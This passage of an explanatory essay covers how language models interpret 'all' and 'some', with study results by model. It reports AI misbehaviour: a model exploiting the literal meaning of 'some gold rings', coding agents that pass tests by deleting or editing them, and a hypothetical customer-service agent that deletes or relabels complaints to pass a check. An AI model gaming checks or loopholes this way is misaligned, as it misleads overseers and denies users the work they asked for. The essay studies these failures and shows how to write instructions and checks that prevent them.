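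The models did much worse without "all". Like the sentences about the sleeping townspeople, "The patients improved" and "The patients didn't improve" are both neither true nor false here. On average, the models answered "neither" to both sentences in only 5% of cases, and they called the negative sentence false 84% of the time. Someone who wants a model to check a claim strictly should therefore write "all the patients" rather than "the patients".

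When the group may be empty, models differ widely. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese, using 24 argument forms that traditional logic accepts. Modern logic accepts only 15 of these forms. The other nine, including the one about centaurs with hooves and hands, are valid only if some group has members. Half of the syllogisms drew a conclusion about things that don't exist. In the prompt, the researchers first asked the model whether the groups were empty and told it to keep that in mind.

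Zang and colleagues report the share t of arguments that a model accepted, and the share m on which it gave the modern answer. The two scores treat the 15 agreed forms alike, so the difference between them comes from the nine disputed forms. The rate i at which the model accepted those nine is therefore

i = 1/2 + 4/3 × (t − m)

For the English versions, this gives:

| Model | Accepted disputed forms about real things | Accepted disputed forms about things that don't exist |
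| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3% | 96% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 6% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 71% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 98% |

GPT-5 consistently used the zero-or-more reading and Llama 3.3 nearly always used the one-or-more reading. The two rows for Qwen3-8B show that letting a model reason before it answers can change the reading it uses. Gemini's results are the strangest, because it inferred "some" mainly when nothing in the group existed. Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to construct without real instances. Gemini may instead have treated the premises as the start of a story, as the Polish students may have done when they read about invented creatures.

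These models are about a year old, so the figures may not hold for the newest ones, but they do show a risk for any system built from several parts. Suppose a backup program uses Python's all() and writes "All backups verified" in its log, although the list of backups was empty. A model that uses the one-or-more reading will wrongly conclude from the log that there is a backup, even though the program and the model each follow a consistent rule.

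Choosing a model by its score on a logic test may not help, because test makers also differ about whether "all" implies that a group has members. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses a test marked on the assumption that every group has members. Modern logic doesn't make that assumption, as the paper's appendix notes. A model that answered as GPT-5 did would lose marks on this test.

Models also vary in whether they infer "not all" from "some". In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only how long each model reasoned before answering. They gave the models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning made the literal reading of "some", "or" or both more common. The rate of the "not all" reading of "some" fell by 51 percentage points in Qwen3-32B, and by 21 points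 in GPT-5 between its lowest and highest effort settings.

Four of the 40 models moved the other way. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less literal about "some" when the answer had to be "yes" or "no", but slightly more literal when there were three possible answers.

To see when the reading changed, the researchers cut the reasoning short at different points and made the model answer. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 points more often after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) than with no reasoning, but 22 points less often after 1,024 tokens. Bott and Noveck found the reverse in people, who took longer to give the answer that fits "not all". With more reasoning, the model improved by about 18 points on a set of questions with indirect answers, so it didn't get worse at understanding speakers in general. The change mainly affected words that logicians also use.

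An instruction that relies on "some" to mean "not all" may therefore work at one effort setting and fail at another. Tests of whether models recognise this inference can give false reassurance. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score, but two other models got every item right without seeing the sentence they were supposed to interpret, so they may have answered "not all" by default.

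A model can also recognise what the user wants and do something else. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many gold rings as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user asked for "some gold rings". In 318 of 480 trials with rings and other objects, Llama 3.1 70B handed over just one, even when it had 10,000. Asked separately whether the user wanted one or more than one, it always answered correctly. One ring arguably fits the literal meaning of "some gold rings", since a plural can apply to a single thing, but the user was asking for more than one.

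The experimenters had given the model a reason to hand over little, and several other models usually handed over more. The result still shows that when a model has a competing goal, testing whether it understands an instruction isn't enough.

### Passing all the tests by changing the tests

"Make all the tests pass" is a common instruction to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. The user wants the agent to repair the program, but the agent can also achieve the stated goal by changing the tests. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) is designed to allow this. The agent can edit every file in its folder, including the tests and the script that runs them. The researchers then check whether its solution works with up to ten more tests that are hidden from the agent.

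Other papers describe ways agents can take such shortcuts. *FrogNano* (2026) lists signs of cheating in a coding agent's work, including changes that delete or relax part of a test and new tests that could never fail, which prove no more than a test of nothing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents reasoning about settings that can cause some tests to be skipped, though it notes that changing such settings can be legitimate. In a case from *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), tests passed only because the agent had made its own replacement for something the software depended on.

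Suppose a project has 40 tests and three fail. If the agent deletes those three, the remaining 37 pass, and "All the tests pass" is true on every reading. Requiring at least one test, as the one-or-more reading does, would reveal the deletions only if the agent had deleted all 40.

The meaning of "all" here depends on when the group is fixed. The user meant the tests that existed when she gave the instruction, but the final check covers those that exist when the agent has finished. She could instead say, "Each of the 40 tests now in the project must still be there, unchanged, and must pass." Running the final check from a copy of the tests that the agent can't edit is safer still.

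### Rewriting one instruction

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells the AI agent that handles customer messages, "Make sure all complaints are answered within a day." Each evening, a program checks the complaints folder for any message that has waited more than 24 hours for a reply. The agent could pass this check by answering the complaints, but also by deleting the difficult ones, relabeling them as "feedback", or hiding the complaints form so that none arrive.

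To rule this out, the owner has to make several decisions:

- The group. Complaints can come by email, through the form or in a review, and someone has to decide which messages count. The list should come from a log that the agent can't edit.
- The empty case. A day without complaints may be a good day, or the form may be broken.
- The minimum number. The plural "complaints" is unlikely to make anyone ignore a single one, but "each complaint" removes the doubt.
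- The exceptions. Some messages are duplicates or abuse, and some need a lawyer. If the agent can decide which ones to leave out, it can leave out any that are hard to answer.
- Removal. Deleting, merging or relabelling a complaint shouldn't take it off the list.
- What counts as an answer. One message sent to every customer might count as answering them all, so the owner should ask for a separate reply to each.

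The rewritten instruction might read:

> Send a separate reply to each message in the complaints log within 24 hours of its arrival, even if there is only one. You may leave a message unanswered only if a supervisor has exempted it. Do not delete, merge or relabel messages, or make it harder for customers to complain. If no complaints arrive on a given day, send a test message through each channel. If every test message reaches the log, report "none received", which counts as success. If any does not, report a fault.

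The shop's technical staff would have to make the log record messages from every channel before the agent sorts them, and mark test messages so that they don't count as complaints. For complaints that arrive on Monday, the check is

∀x((Cx ∧ ¬Ex) → Rx)

where C stands for "is a complaint that arrived on Monday", E for "a supervisor has exempted it" and R for "got its own reply within 24 hours". The program can't finish this check until the end of Tuesday, because a complaint that arrives just before midnight on Monday still has almost a day to run.

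The table compares the two versions. In each row, the agent answered on time every complaint not mentioned as a problem.

| What happened | Original check | Rewritten instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten complaints arrived and the agent answered them all | pass | pass |
| One complaint arrived and the agent answered it | pass | pass |
| Ten arrived and the agent deleted two without replying | pass | fail |
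| Ten arrived and the agent relabelled two as feedback without replying | pass | fail |
| None arrived and the test messages got through | pass | pass |
| None arrived because the form was broken | pass | fault |

The formula still has an empty case that the instruction doesn't mention. If two complaints arrive and a supervisor exempts both, no complaints are left to answer, just as no pets are left to consider when Pavel's only two are cockroaches. The check passes, as it should if the supervisor had good reasons. But the owner would probably want to know if this happened every day.

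An empty group should count as success when the instruction describes what to do if something happens, and it would be fine, or even better, if it never did, as with complaints, trespassers and overheating. It should count as failure when the point is to have the things in the group, as with backups and fire extinguishers. "All our backups work" is no comfort to a company that has none, so the goal should include a minimum, such as "There must be at least two backups, and each must work".

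It also matters why the group is empty. Having no complaints is good news if the customers are happy, but not if the agent has hidden the form. The owner may not foresee every way a group could become empty, but she can ask for numbers instead of the word "all". If she reads "12 received, 11 answered on time, 1 exempted", she can check the total against the log. If she reads "0 received", she can ask why, whereas "All complaints answered" would look the same on a quiet day as on a day when the form was broken.
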